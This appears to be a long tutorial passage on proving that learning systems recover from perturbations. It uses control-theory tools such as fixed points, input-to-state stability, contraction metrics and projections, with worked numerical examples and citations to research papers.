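# Proving That Learning Systems Recover from Perturbation

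## What a recovery guarantee says

A learning system is a program, or a machine run by one, whose behaviour comes from fitting parameters to data rather than from instructions someone wrote out in full. Examples include language models, credit-scoring models and many robot controllers. All of them can be disturbed, for example when a hardware fault flips bits in the stored parameters, a gust hits a drone, or someone slips bad examples into the training data. A recovery guarantee is a mathematical proof that, after a specified kind of disturbance, the system's own operation returns it to the behaviour its designers want.

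NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards agency, lists "secure and resilient" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The framework, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, defines resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". A proof must specify much that this definition leaves open, including how far the event may push the system and whether "normal" means good. The tools for doing so come mostly from control theory, the branch of engineering used to keep aircraft and power plants steady.

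### States, rules and disturbances

Control theorists describe a system by its state, the quantity that changes from step to step. If x(k) is the state at step k and F is the rule that updates it, then x(k+1) = F(x(k)). A disturbance d(k) adds a push at each step:

x(k+1) = F(x(k)) + d(k).

*Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) uses this form and counts a neural network's learning error as part of the disturbance, so one proof can cover both the wind and an imperfectly trained controller.

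The letter x can stand for very different things.

- Activations, the numbers inside a network while it runs. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recurrent network that Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, took apart, solves Sudoku puzzles by passing one vector of activations through the same block again and again. Each pass is a step.
- Weights, the parameters that training adjusts. With a single weight w, a loss of (w − 3)²/2 and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent follows the rule w → 0.9w + 0.3. A corrupted batch of data adds a push.
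- A physical position. For a hovering drone the state is its position and speed, F combines the physics with the controller's corrections, and a gust supplies d.
- A data distribution. Election forecasts affect campaign spending and turnout, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, note, and so a forecasting model alters the data on which its successor trains. Each retraining is a step.

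### Fixed points and basins

The rule x → 0.5x + 1 leaves x = 2 unchanged, so 2 is a fixed point of the rule. If a perturbation moves the state to 10, the next values are 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25. The distance from 2 starts at 8 and halves at each step, as it would from any other starting number.

A perturbation can also change the rule. If a fault turns the 1 into 1.5, the fixed point moves to 3, and the state still settles there. In a network that reuses one block, a flipped bit in the activations displaces the state, while a flipped bit in the weights changes F. A proof that displaced states return under the original F does not cover a change to F.

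The rule x → x² has two fixed points, 0 and 1. From 0.9 the state runs through 0.81, 0.66 and 0.43 towards 0; from 1.1 it runs through 1.21, 1.46 and 2.14 and grows without limit. The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting states from which the system converges to it. For 0 under this rule, the basin is the interval between −1 and 1. The point 0 is therefore locally stable, meaning that the system returns to it after a small displacement but not after a large one. Under x → 0.5x + 1, the point 2 is globally stable because its basin is the whole line. A globally stable fixed point has to be the only one, as *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (2018) notes, since a system that starts at a second fixed point never leaves it. So for any system with two fixed points, a guarantee of return to one of them can only be local.

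"Attractor" is a wider term than "fixed point". It also covers larger sets towards which nearby states move, such as a cycle that the system repeats.

A proof that a system returns to a point can be correct without limiting how far the system strays first, which matters for safety. A point is stable in the strict sense if a small enough displacement never grows large, and *Learning advanced mathematical computations from examples* (2020) warns that attraction alone does not guarantee this. Suppose a state moves around a circular track by the rule t → √t, where t is its position as a fraction of a lap from the start line. A nudge to 0.01 leads to 0.1, 0.32, 0.56, 0.75 and so on towards 1, which is the start line again. Every forward nudge ends in a return, but however small the nudge, the state first moves at least a quarter of a lap away. Mathematicians therefore call a point "asymptotically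 stable" only if it both attracts nearby states and keeps small displacements small.

### Four promises that sound alike

Terms for recovery vary a good deal between fields. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) reports that "engineering resilience" usually means the speed of return to the original equilibrium, while "ecological resilience" can mean how far the system is from conditions that would tip it into another attractor. Some authors in those fields also call a system resilient if outside intervention can push it back with little effort after it has tipped. That is rescue rather than recovery, because recovery requires the system to return through its own dynamics. It is safer to ignore the labels and ask which of four guarantees a proof provides.

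**Bounded deviation**, or robustness, means that a perturbation of bounded size changes behaviour by a bounded amount. The system need not return to its original behaviour. The rule x → x meets this guarantee, yet a push of 1 leaves the state off by 1 forever. A bound can also be too loose to be useful. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, point out that a standard recurrent network with sigmoid activations, which squash any input into a fixed interval, always has bounded states. Inside that interval, its trajectories can still be chaotic, with neighbouring states separating quickly.

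**Eventual return.** The state converges to its target, with no guarantee of how fast. For example, repeatedly applying the rule x → x/(1 + x) makes any positive x converge to 0. Starting from 1, it gives 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. It takes 99 steps to reach 0.01 and 999 to reach 0.001, so ten times the precision takes about ten times as many steps.

**Return at a stated rate.** *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Linear Complementarity Systems* (2020) gives the usual form, exponential stability, in which the distance from equilibrium after k steps is below c·μ^k times the initial distance. The bound shrinks only if μ is below 1. For x → 0.5x + 1, μ is 0.5, and a displacement of 8 falls below 0.01 in 10 steps. The constant c matters as much as μ because it allows the disturbance to grow before it shrinks. With c = 100 and μ = 0.9, the bound stays above the initial distance until step 44.

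**Return to a neighbourhood while disturbances continue.** Real disturbances seldom stop after one push. Let the rule x → 0.5x + 1 suffer an extra push of at most 0.1 at every step, and write e(k) for the distance from 2. Then e(k+1) is at most 0.5·e(k) + 0.1. Applying this repeatedly gives

e(k) ≤ 0.5^k · e(0) + 0.2 · (1 − 0.5^k).

The effect of the initial displacement fades, but continued pushes can keep the state up to 0.2 away from its resting point of 2. This limit is the largest push, 0.1, divided by 1 − 0.5. It cannot be lowered, because a constant push of 0.1 makes the state settle at 2.2. Tsukamoto and colleagues derive the same two-part bound for any rule that shrinks distances by a constant factor.

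The general name for this kind of guarantee is input-to-state stability (ISS), which the control theorist Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. *Differentially Private Average Consensus* (2015) states it for systems that move in steps: the size of the state at step k is at most β(initial size, k) + γ(largest disturbance), where β shrinks to zero as k grows and γ is zero when the disturbance is zero. Mironchenko (2024), in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*, contrasts ISS with two weaker statements, that the undisturbed system returns to its target and that the disturbed one ends up near it. Once someone has worked out β and γ, an engineer can use them to determine how fast the system recovers, which neither weaker statement allows.

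A linear system that recovers from any single push will also cope with a steady one, but a nonlinear system may not. *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior* (Sontag, 2021) gives a continuous-time counterexample in which x changes at the rate −x + (x² + 1)u, where u is the disturbance. With u = 0, the state returns to 0 from anywhere, exponentially fast. With u held at 1, the rate is positive everywhere, and a state that starts at 0 reaches infinity in about 2.4 units of time. Solving for the fixed points at u = 0.4 gives 0.5 and 2. States that start below 2 settle at 0.5 and states that start above 2 diverge to infinity, so this smaller constant push still shrinks the basin of attraction, which was the whole line at u = 0. Even a disturbance that fades to zero can prevent recovery. If u starts at about 0.71 and decays as 1/√(2t + 2), a state that starts at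 √2 grows forever as √(2t + 2).

Sontag's remedy is to add a single linear term, −x, to the controller. This puts a −x³ term into the equation, which outgrows the (x² + 1)u term and makes the system input-to-state stable. A designer who had tested only single pushes would have had no reason to add the linear term.

Trained systems show the same kind of mismatch. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers teams of agents that learn by trial and error. Some policies recover well from odd starting positions, including those caused by an adversary, but fail under persistent observation noise or external forces. Others work reliably through continuous noise but cannot recover from an odd starting position, often because training rarely included one.

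### Returning to the wrong place

All four guarantees concern distance from some target, and they can hold even if the target is bad. The desired set is the set of states in which the system behaves as wanted. If the desired set for x → 0.5x + 1 is the interval from 3 to 5, a state that starts at 4 moves to 3, then to 2.5, and never re-enters the set, even though every theorem about its return to 2 remains true.

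Miller and colleagues constructed a case in which this happens to a model through retraining. The model has one parameter θ, and deploying it shifts the data to the single value z = 0.75θ. The loss is −θz + θ²/2. Each retraining treats z as fixed and picks the θ with the lowest loss, which is θ = z. Retraining therefore multiplies the parameter by 0.75 each time, so the only fixed point is 0 and any perturbation of the parameter dies away at a known rate. However, the operator incurs the loss on the data that results from deploying the model. Substituting z = 0.75θ turns that loss into −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0, the point to which retraining returns the model.

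When θ can range from −10 to 10, the best models are at the two ends, where the loss is −25. Retraining from θ = 10 moves θ to 7.5, 5.6 and then 4.2, and the loss rises to −14.1, −7.9 and then −4.4, even though each new model is the best one for the data available at that step. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models that alter their own data, makes the general point that the optimal model need not be stable.

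Stable and optimal models are sometimes close together. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which set up this framework, proved a limit on the distance between them under certain conditions on the loss. In the example above, that limit is 15. Every allowed model is within 10 of 0, so the theorem holds but doesn't rule out any of them.

Miller and colleagues constructed their example as an illustration, but Ren and Liu found the same behavior in a trained network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. On some Sudoku puzzles, the model's activations have two attracting fixed points, one that decodes to the correct grid and one that decodes to a wrong grid. The model reaches the correct point in one or two passes if it starts nearer to that point, but if it starts nearer to the wrong one, it stays there for many passes or permanently. The wrong point appears to be a shallow local minimum in the number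 of broken Sudoku rules, so small moves away from it break more rules.

Ren and Liu also found correct answers that were not fixed points. On puzzles with only a row or a single cell left to fill, the model kept its solution stable about 75% of the time. In the remaining cases, it often reached the correct grid and then moved away from it.

Proving that a model has a fixed point does not prove that the fixed point is the correct answer. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a looped model whose update has a fixed point for any weights. Training determines which fixed point the iteration reaches, and on a few held-out puzzles the model still settles on a stable, incorrect grid.

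### The five parts of a claim

A complete recovery claim, including one about a neural network, needs five parts: the state, the distance, the class of perturbations, the desired set and the time allowed. For the rule x → 0.5x + 1, the state is the number x, and distance is the absolute difference between two numbers. The perturbations are one displacement of up to 8 from the fixed point, followed by pushes of at most 0.1 at every step. The desired set runs from 1.7 to 2.3, and the state enters it within 7 steps and stays there. Anyone can check this claim against the bound above.

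Specifying which variables count as the state also determines what the proof holds constant. Manchester and colleagues define a contracting model as one in which trajectories from any two starting states converge exponentially, given the same inputs. Both trajectories also use the same parameters, so a proof of contraction covers recovery from corrupted activations but not from corrupted weights.

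The distance must be linked to behaviour, because a small change in a network's internal vector may or may not change the answer, depending on how sensitive the final layer is. Daulbaev and colleagues avoid this problem by using a state that consists of probabilities, with one list for each Sudoku cell. If the probabilities of a cell's two most likely digits differ by more than twice the size of a step (measured in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes), that step cannot change the cell's answer. For example, if the probabilities differ by 0.3, a step of 0.1 cannot change the answer.

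The class of perturbations a guarantee covers has to match what can go wrong, and a perturbation's effect depends on more than its size. Ren and Liu report that pushing the reasoning model's activations in an arbitrary direction typically wrecks its computation. They also report that relabelling the puzzle's digits often helps the model escape a wrong answer, even though this too sends the activations along a new path.

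The desired set has to be wide enough to allow for the disturbances that remain. If the interval in the example were narrowed to 1.9 to 2.1, no time limit would make the guarantee true, because steady pushes can hold the state at 2.2.

A recovery guarantee should limit how far the system deviates as well as how long it takes to recover. For AI agents that manage congestion on a power grid, *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) proposes measuring the area between the reward curves of a disturbed and an undisturbed agent, and checking whether the disturbed agent regains its original level. But a deep, short failure and a shallow, long one can cover the same area, and on a grid the deep one may cause a blackout before the agent recovers.

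## Proving recovery with a contraction

The rule x → 0.5x + 1 returns to 2 after any push because it halves the distance between any two numbers, whether or not one of them is 2. Mathematicians call a rule F a contraction if some number c below 1, the contraction factor, satisfies

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ c·|x − y| for every pair of states x and y.

The bars stand for distance. This definition doesn't include a target, so an engineer doesn't need to know where a system will settle to prove that it recovers.

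### Banach's theorem

Contraction proofs rely on a theorem from Stefan Banach's 1920 doctoral thesis. Conrad's *The Contraction Mapping Theorem* states that a contraction that maps a complete space into itself has exactly one fixed point, and that applying the contraction repeatedly converges to that point from any starting point. A space is complete if every sequence whose terms eventually all lie arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. The real line and every closed interval on it are complete.

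The proof is short. If p and q are both fixed points, then |p − q| = |F(p) − F(q)| ≤ c·|p − q|. Since c is below 1, the distance must be zero, so there is at most one fixed point. To find it, start anywhere and call the successive states x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on. Each step is at most c times as long as the one before, so all the steps from step n onwards add up to at most

(cⁿ + cⁿ⁺¹ + …)·|x(1) − x(0)| = cⁿ/(1 − c) · |x(1) − x(0)|.

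This total tends to zero as n grows, so the states form a Cauchy sequence, which converges to a limit p because the space is complete. F never increases distances, so F(x(n)) tends to F(p). Since F(x(n)) = x(n+1), it also tends to p, and so F(p) = p.

Conrad derives a corollary that helps rule out recovery to the wrong place. If a contraction maps a closed set into itself, its fixed point lies in that set. So it is enough to check that one step never carries a state out of the desired set. For example, the rule x → 0.5x + 1 maps the interval from 1.7 to 2.3 into the interval from 1.85 to 2.15. If the first interval is the desired set, it must contain the fixed point, which we don't need to compute. The same rule maps the interval from 3 to 5 to the interval from 2.5 to 3.5, which is partly outside the original, so the corollary doesn't apply to that desired set.

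Conrad also shows that while a system runs undisturbed, its remaining distance to the fixed point is at most c/(1 − c) times the length of its last step. With c = 0.9, a last step of 0.01 means the state is within 0.09 of the fixed point. With c = 0.999, the same step allows a distance of almost 10. A small last step is therefore weak evidence of convergence unless we know c.

### One push and many pushes

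Write e(k) for the distance from the fixed point p after k steps. Since F leaves p where it is, e(k+1) = |F(x(k)) − F(p)| ≤ c·e(k). After a single push, then,

e(k) ≤ cᵏ·e(0).

If a further disturbance of size at most d follows every step, then e(k+1) ≤ c·e(k) + d, as in the earlier example with c = 0.5. After k steps the multiplier of d is 1 + c + … + cᵏ⁻¹, which sums to (1 − cᵏ)/(1 − c), and so

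e(k) ≤ cᵏ·e(0) + d·(1 − cᵏ)/(1 − c).

The second term never exceeds d/(1 − c).

Take c = 0.9. A push of size 10 leaves at most 0.108 after 43 steps and 0.097 after 44, so the guarantee of being within 0.1 starts at step 44. If disturbances of up to 0.1 continue, the long-run error is at most 0.1/0.1 = 1, ten times the size of each disturbance. Both figures are very sensitive to c once it gets close to 1:

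| Contraction factor c | Steps to fall below a hundredth of the initial error | Long-run error limit for d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 100 |

A proof that a system contracts with some factor below 1 may be of no practical use unless it also states the factor.

The same bound covers a permanent fault in the rule. If a fault turns F into G, and their outputs never differ by more than d, then running G is equivalent to running F with a disturbance of at most d at every step. The state ends within d/(1 − c) of the old fixed point. For the earlier fault that turned 0.5x + 1 into 0.5x + 1.5, d is 0.5 and the bound is 1, which is the distance the fixed point moved. A contraction proof therefore shows that the system is robust to faults of this kind, but not that it recovers from them.

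Sometimes the equilibrium keeps moving, as when a controller tracks a changing target. *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, by Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, treats this case in continuous time, where distances shrink like e⁻ʳᵗ at a contraction rate r. Let ℓ measure how strongly an outside parameter affects the rule. In the long run, the state lags behind the moving equilibrium by at most ℓ/r² times the speed at which the parameter changes, so halving r quadruples the bound. The rate is squared because slower contraction makes the equilibrium shift further for the same change in the parameter and also makes the state take longer to catch up.

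### Finding the contraction factor

For a smooth rule, the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) lets us find c without checking every pair of states, which would be impossible. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (Davydov and Bullo, 2024) gives the smallest valid c as the largest operator norm of the Jacobian at any state. The operator norm is the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The bound holds for long displacements as well as tiny ones because a straight line between two states is a chain of tiny displacements, none of which grows by more than a factor of c.

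In one dimension the Jacobian is the slope. Conrad's example is the rule x → cos x, which maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself. The factor c is the size of the steepest slope on that interval, which is sin 1, or about 0.8415. Over the whole line the slope reaches 1 in size, so no factor below 1 works there. Starting from 0, the bound from Banach's proof guarantees an accuracy of 0.001 only at step 51, while the last-step check confirms it at step 22. The gap arises because c is set by the steepest slope in the interval, while the slope at the fixed point, near 0.739, is only about 0.67 in size.

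Training gives a case that anyone can work by hand. Let a model have two weights, a and b, and the loss (a² + 10b²)/2. The gradient is (a, 10b), and gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 subtracts a tenth of it:

a → a − 0.1a = 0.9a, b → b − 0.1·10b = 0.

The Jacobian is the same everywhere, with 0.9 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its operator norm is 0.9, so c = 0.9. With a step size above 0.2, the b weight would grow instead of shrinking. A fault that moves the weights to (10, 10) leaves them at (9, 0) one step later, and after that the error shrinks by a tenth per step. If a corrupted gradient keeps adding 0.1 to a, that weight settles at 1, which equals the limit d/(1 − c). The same corruption of b leaves an error of only 0.1. The bound has to cover disturbances in the slowest direction, so it can overstate the error from a disturbance in another direction.

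A network's Jacobian changes from state to state, so we need a bound that holds at every state. Consider a small recurrent network that updates its activations by x → tanh(Wx + u), where u is the input and W is the matrix with rows (0.4, 0.3) and (−0.2, 0.5). The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so each entry of the Jacobian is at most as large in absolute value as the matching entry of W. If we measure distance by the largest change in any one activation, the operator norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values, which is 0.7 for W. So c is at most 0.7 for every input and state, and we can calculate this bound without running the network.

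Evaluating the Jacobian at many sampled states is much easier, but it gives only a lower bound on c, because the map may be steeper between the samples. The proof needs an upper bound. Bullo and colleagues get one by bounding each entry of the Jacobian over a whole box of states with interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. They apply this method to a model of a robot arm. The resulting bound is valid but often loose, because the worst values of different entries may never occur at the same state.

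### The distance decides the proof

A rule can fail to be a contraction under one distance and be one under another. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, illustrates the problem with a shear matrix, whose rows are (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9). As an update rule it reads

x₁ → 0.9x₁ + 5x₂, x₂ → 0.9x₂.

A disturbance of (0, 1) becomes (5, 0.9) after one step, so its length grows more than fivefold. The operator norm is about 5.16, so the contraction proof fails in ordinary distance. But both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the spectral radius, which is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, is also 0.9. The spectral radius sets the long-run rate of decay, and when it is below 1, every disturbance of a linear system dies out. After k steps, the disturbance (0, 1) becomes (5k·0.9ᵏ⁻¹, 0.9ᵏ). Its length peaks at about 19.4 around steps 9 and 10 and does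 not fall back below 1 until step 55.

To repair the proof, give the second coordinate a weight of 50, so that the length of (x₁, x₂) becomes the square root of x₁² + (50x₂)². In terms of w = 50x₂ the rule is

x₁ → 0.9x₁ + 0.1w, w → 0.9w,

and its operator norm is about 0.951. Under the weighted distance the rule is a contraction, and Banach's theorem applies in full.

Converting back to ordinary length loosens the bound. A weighted length is between 1 and 50 times the ordinary length, so the ordinary error after k steps is at most 50·0.951ᵏ times the initial one. This bound first drops below the initial error at step 79, whereas the actual error from the disturbance (0, 1) does so at step 55. The conversion has a larger effect for continuing disturbances. Pushes with an ordinary size of 0.1 can have a weighted size of 5, which gives a limit of 5/(1 − 0.951), or about 103. Putting the 0.9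 from the eigenvalues into d/(1 − c) would give a limit of 1, which is too small by a factor of 50, because a constant push of 0.1 on x₂ holds the state about 50 away from zero.

A heavier weight improves the rate and worsens the conversion. With a weight of 500 the factor falls to 0.905, close to the spectral radius, but the limit on the long-run error rises to about 526. For this matrix 50 is close to the best compromise, and any weight below about 26 gives no contraction at all. Davydov and Bullo put the general search in a form that a computer can solve. For a linear rule with matrix A, one looks for a positive definite matrix P (one that assigns every nonzero vector a positive squared length xᵀPx) such that

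AᵀPA ⪯ c²P.

The sign ⪯ means the squared lengths on the left never exceed those on the right. A matrix P that satisfies this inequality for some c below 1 exists whenever the spectral radius is below 1. In the example, P has 1 and 2,500 on its diagonal.

The spectral radius also does not show how fragile the shear rule is. If the 0 in the matrix becomes 0.01, so that x₁ feeds back slightly into x₂, the eigenvalues become 1.12 and 0.68, and disturbances grow without limit. This growth begins once the entry exceeds 0.002. The fragility is visible in the weighted proof, which multiplies a change in that entry by 50 and has a margin of only 0.049. It therefore guarantees recovery for any change smaller than about 0.00097.

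Davydov and Bullo state the matching result for systems built from parts. Even if each part contracts on its own, the whole system is guaranteed to contract only if the matrix of the parts' contraction factors and mutual influences has a spectral radius below 1. One-way influence meets this condition however strong it is, but feedback between parts may not.

For nonlinear rules, eigenvalues reliably indicate recovery only close to a fixed point. Elsewhere the Jacobian changes as the state moves, and a product of matrices can grow even if each has a spectral radius of 0.9. For example, when the shear matrix alternates with its transpose, some disturbance grows by a factor of about 26.6 every two steps. Buehlmaier also found a gap between operator norm and spectral radius in small looped transformers, which apply one block of weights repeatedly. At every fixed point confirmed in one family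 of models, the operator norm was above 1 and the spectral radius was below 1.

Freedom to choose the distance can also make a proof meaningless. Conrad cites a converse of Banach's theorem under which even the doubling rule x → 2x is a contraction for some complete distance on the line. In that distance, the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on approach 0. A proof should therefore give finite factors for converting the chosen distance to ordinary distance, or to behaviour, and no such factors exist for the doubling rule.

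### Metrics that vary with the state

A fixed set of weights may suit one part of the state space and not another. In 1998 Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine generalised the method by letting the weights depend on the state. A contraction metric assigns to each state x a positive definite matrix M(x), and a tiny displacement δ at x has squared length δᵀM(x)δ. One step of the rule turns δ into J(x)δ, where J is the Jacobian, and moves it to the state F(x), where the matrix M(F(x)) measures it. For steps in discrete time, Tsukamoto and colleagues give the condition

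J(x)ᵀ M(F(x)) J(x) ⪯ c² M(x) for every state x.

In continuous time, the condition becomes Ṁ + MJ + JᵀM ⪯ −2αM, where J is now the Jacobian of the rate of change, Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the trajectory, and α is the contraction rate.

Under the discrete condition, each step shrinks every tiny displacement by the factor c. Two distant states can be joined by a path, which one step of the rule maps to a path between the next two states. The step shrinks each small piece of the path by c, so it shrinks the total length by c too. Any two trajectories therefore converge exponentially. If the squared scale of M always lies between a lower bound m and an upper bound m′, converting to ordinary distance introduces a factor of √(m′/m), and Tsukamoto and colleagues derive a long-run error of at most √(m′/m)·d/(1 − c). For the shear matrix, m is 1 and m′ is 2,500, which reproduces the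 factor of 50.

The rule x → x² shows what varying the metric can achieve. Its slope is 2x, so in ordinary distance it contracts only where |x| is below 1/2, which is half the width of its basin around 0. The states 0.9 and 0.89 move to 0.81 and 0.7921, and the gap between them grows from 0.01 to 0.018. Now measure a tiny gap δ at x as δ/(1 − x²)², which magnifies distances near the edge of the basin. The rule turns δ into 2xδ and x into x², and since 1 − x⁴ = (1 − x²)(1 + x²), the measured gap changes by the factor

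2|x|/(1 + x²)².

This is never more than 0.65. In the new measure, the gap between 0.9 and 0.89 shrinks from about 0.25 to 0.14. One contraction proof now covers any closed interval inside the basin, including the interval from −0.9 to 0.9. The conversion factor is about 28 at 0.9 and about 2,500 at 0.99, so the guarantee weakens as a disturbance pushes the state closer to the edge.

Proving that neighbouring trajectories converge is different from proving that one known equilibrium is stable. Tsukamoto and colleagues give a continuous-time system in which x₁ changes at the rate −x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₂ at the rate −x₁² − x₂. The distance from the origin shrinks in exact proportion to e⁻ᵗ from every starting point. But if two trajectories start near (0, 3) with a small gap in x₁, the gap grows to about two and a half times its initial size before it closes. Ordinary distance can therefore be used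 to prove that the origin is stable, but not that the system is contracting.

Their converse example is a state x that changes at the rate −x + eᵗ. Any two trajectories approach each other like e⁻ᵗ, so the effect of any perturbation dies out, yet every trajectory grows without bound. When the rule changes with time, contraction proves that the system returns to the trajectory it would have followed undisturbed, but not that this trajectory stays in the desired set. The advantage is that one proof covers every trajectory, so a robot that follows a new path each day doesn't need a new stability proof for each path.

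For rules that do not change with time, the two kinds of proof are more closely related than these examples suggest. Davydov and Bullo note that any system with an exponentially stable equilibrium contracts under a suitable metric inside the basin of attraction. So a metric usually exists, and the hard part is finding it. Engineers search for one by convex optimisation or train a neural network to supply it, as Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran do in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025).

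### How contraction proofs fail

Most flawed proofs go wrong in the assumptions. A common flaw is assuming c instead of computing it. A theorem that begins "Let the update be a contraction with factor c" can be valid without establishing that the system at hand is a contraction. Estimating c from samples is little better when c is near 1. If the estimate from sampled Jacobians is 0.9 and the true factor is 0.99, the long-run error can be ten times the calculated limit.

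A proof can also fail because the state leaves the region where c holds. For example, the rule x → 0.5x + 1 halves distances on the interval from 0 to 1 but has no fixed point there, since it maps 1 to 1.5. The same problem can arise with gradient descent on a loss with several minima. Davydov and Bullo point out that gradient descent contracts around a minimum only where the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature stays above some positive number.

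There is a simple test for whether the region is large enough. Suppose that c holds within a radius r of some guess x̂ at the fixed point. If

|F(x̂) − x̂| + d ≤ (1 − c)·r,

then no disturbance of size up to d can carry a state in this ball out of it. To see why, note that a state in the ball lands within c·r of F(x̂), and the disturbance and the error in the guess use up no more than the rest of the radius. With c = 0.9, r = 2 and a guess that moves by 0.05 in one step, the proof tolerates disturbances of up to 0.15. Larger ones may still be harmless, but the contraction argument no longer covers them.

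Completeness seldom fails for ordinary vectors of activations or weights, but it can fail when the definition of the state excludes a boundary. For example, halving is a contraction on the positive numbers but has no fixed point there, because repeated halving converges to 0, which is not in the set. Similarly, if the state is a variance that must be positive, a contraction proof may show convergence to 0, which is not an allowed state.

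The subtlest failure is a rule that shrinks every distance but has no uniform factor below 1. Conrad's example is x → x + 1/x for x of at least 1. Any two states move closer together at every step, yet the sequence from 1 runs through 2, 2.5, 2.9 and 3.24 and grows without bound. The shrinking becomes so weak at large x that no fixed point exists. On a closed and bounded set, a theorem by Michael Edelstein guarantees a fixed point and convergence to it, but gives no rate. The rule x → x/(1 + x) on the interval from 0 to 1 also shrinks distances without a uniform factor, which explains its slow return to 0. Small continuing disturbances also cause much larger errors under this rule, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the push. A constant push of 0.01 holds the state at about 0.105, and a push a hundred times smaller holds it at about 0.01.

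Even if a rule stretches distances in a single step, its recovery may still be provable over several steps. Conrad shows that if some fixed number of steps together form a contraction, the original rule has a unique fixed point and converges to it from every starting point. Fifty-five steps of the shear rule shrink every ordinary distance to at most 0.93 times its original size, so this route proves recovery without any reweighting. It places no useful limit on the size of a disturbance within each block of 55 steps, where it can grow more than nineteenfold before it fades.

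## Using projections, and how they can undo a contraction

The rule x → 0.5x + 1 is a contraction, but it carries states out of the interval from 3 to 5, because its fixed point is 2. If that interval is the desired set, an engineer can follow every step with a projection, which moves the state to the nearest point of the interval. A state at 4 goes to 3. The rule then gives 2.5, the projection moves the state back to 3, and it stays there. If the state is pushed to 20, the next three states are 5, 3.5 and 3.

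The added operation is a projection, which sends each point to the nearest point of a chosen set. A projection onto a suitable set preserves any contraction it follows. But if the set is unsuitable, or distances are measured in two different ways, the projection can make a recovering system diverge.

### Convex sets and other sets

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and closed if it contains its own boundary. If C is closed and convex, every point x has exactly one nearest point P(x) in C, and

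|P(x) − P(y)| ≤ |x − y| for every x and y.

Projection onto C is therefore nonexpansive, meaning that it never increases the distance between two points.

To prove this, write p for P(x) and q for P(y). The line from p to q lies in C, and p is the point of C nearest to x, so moving from p towards q cannot bring us closer to x. The direction from p to q therefore makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction from p to x, or in symbols (x − p)·(q − p) ≤ 0. The same argument at q gives (y − q)·(p − q) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

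|q − p|² ≤ (y − x)·(q − p) ≤ |y − x|·|q − p|,

and dividing by |q − p| gives the result. The proof works for ordinary length and for any weighted length, as long as "nearest" and "distance" use the same weights.

The factor here is 1 and cannot be lower in general, because a projection does not move points already in C. So a projection can preserve convergence but cannot create it.

The result fails when C is not convex. Suppose C contains only the points −1 and 1. Projection sends 0.01 to 1 and −0.01 to −1, so two states 0.02 apart end up 2 apart. The point 0 is equally close to both points of C, so its projection is ambiguous. If a system halves its state and then projects onto C, both −1 and 1 are fixed points. After a push from 1 to −0.01, the state moves to −1 at the next step and stays there, even though halving alone is a contraction. Rounding a stored weight to the nearest value on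 a grid is a projection of this kind, so two nearly equal weights on either side of a rounding boundary end up a full grid step apart.

### What a projection requires

A disturbance that occurs before the projection can't move the state out of the set, and if one occurs after it, the projection at the next step returns the state to the set, however large the disturbance was. Projection also helps when the contraction factor holds only in a limited region, because projecting onto a closed convex part of that region keeps the state where the proof applies.

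To project onto a set, the designer has to know the set and be able to compute the nearest point in it. For an interval, that means clipping the number, and for a ball, it means shortening any vector that is too long. A matrix formula gives the nearest point in a linear subspace. No one has a formula for the set of weights at which a language model refuses dangerous requests, or a complete test of whether given weights belong to it.

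The projection also has to keep running. In the example above, the state stays at 3 only because the projection undoes the rule's pull towards 2 at every step. If a fault disables the projection, the state leaves the desired set.

### One norm for both steps

A norm is a way of measuring the length of a vector. Suppose F is a contraction with factor c in some norm, and P is nonexpansive in the same norm. Then

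|P(F(x)) − P(F(y))| ≤ |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ c·|x − y|,

so F followed by P is also a contraction with factor c. If F contracts in one norm and P is nonexpansive only in another, the two inequalities no longer join up.

Applying a projection after a contraction can make the iteration diverge. Let F send the pair (x₁, x₂) to (0.9x₂, 0.9x₂). F is a contraction with factor 0.9 in the max norm, which measures a pair by its larger entry in absolute value. Let P be the orthogonal projection onto the line of points (w, 2w). P sends (1, 1) to (0.6, 1.2), which reduces the Euclidean length but increases the larger entry by 20%. From the point (1, 2) on the line, F gives (1.8, 1.8), and P then gives (1.08, 2.16). Each round multiplies the state by 1.08, so it grows without limit.

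The argument also fails in the Euclidean norm. P is nonexpansive in that norm, but F stretches (0, 1) to (0.9, 0.9), which has length about 1.27.

### Value learning from the policy's own data

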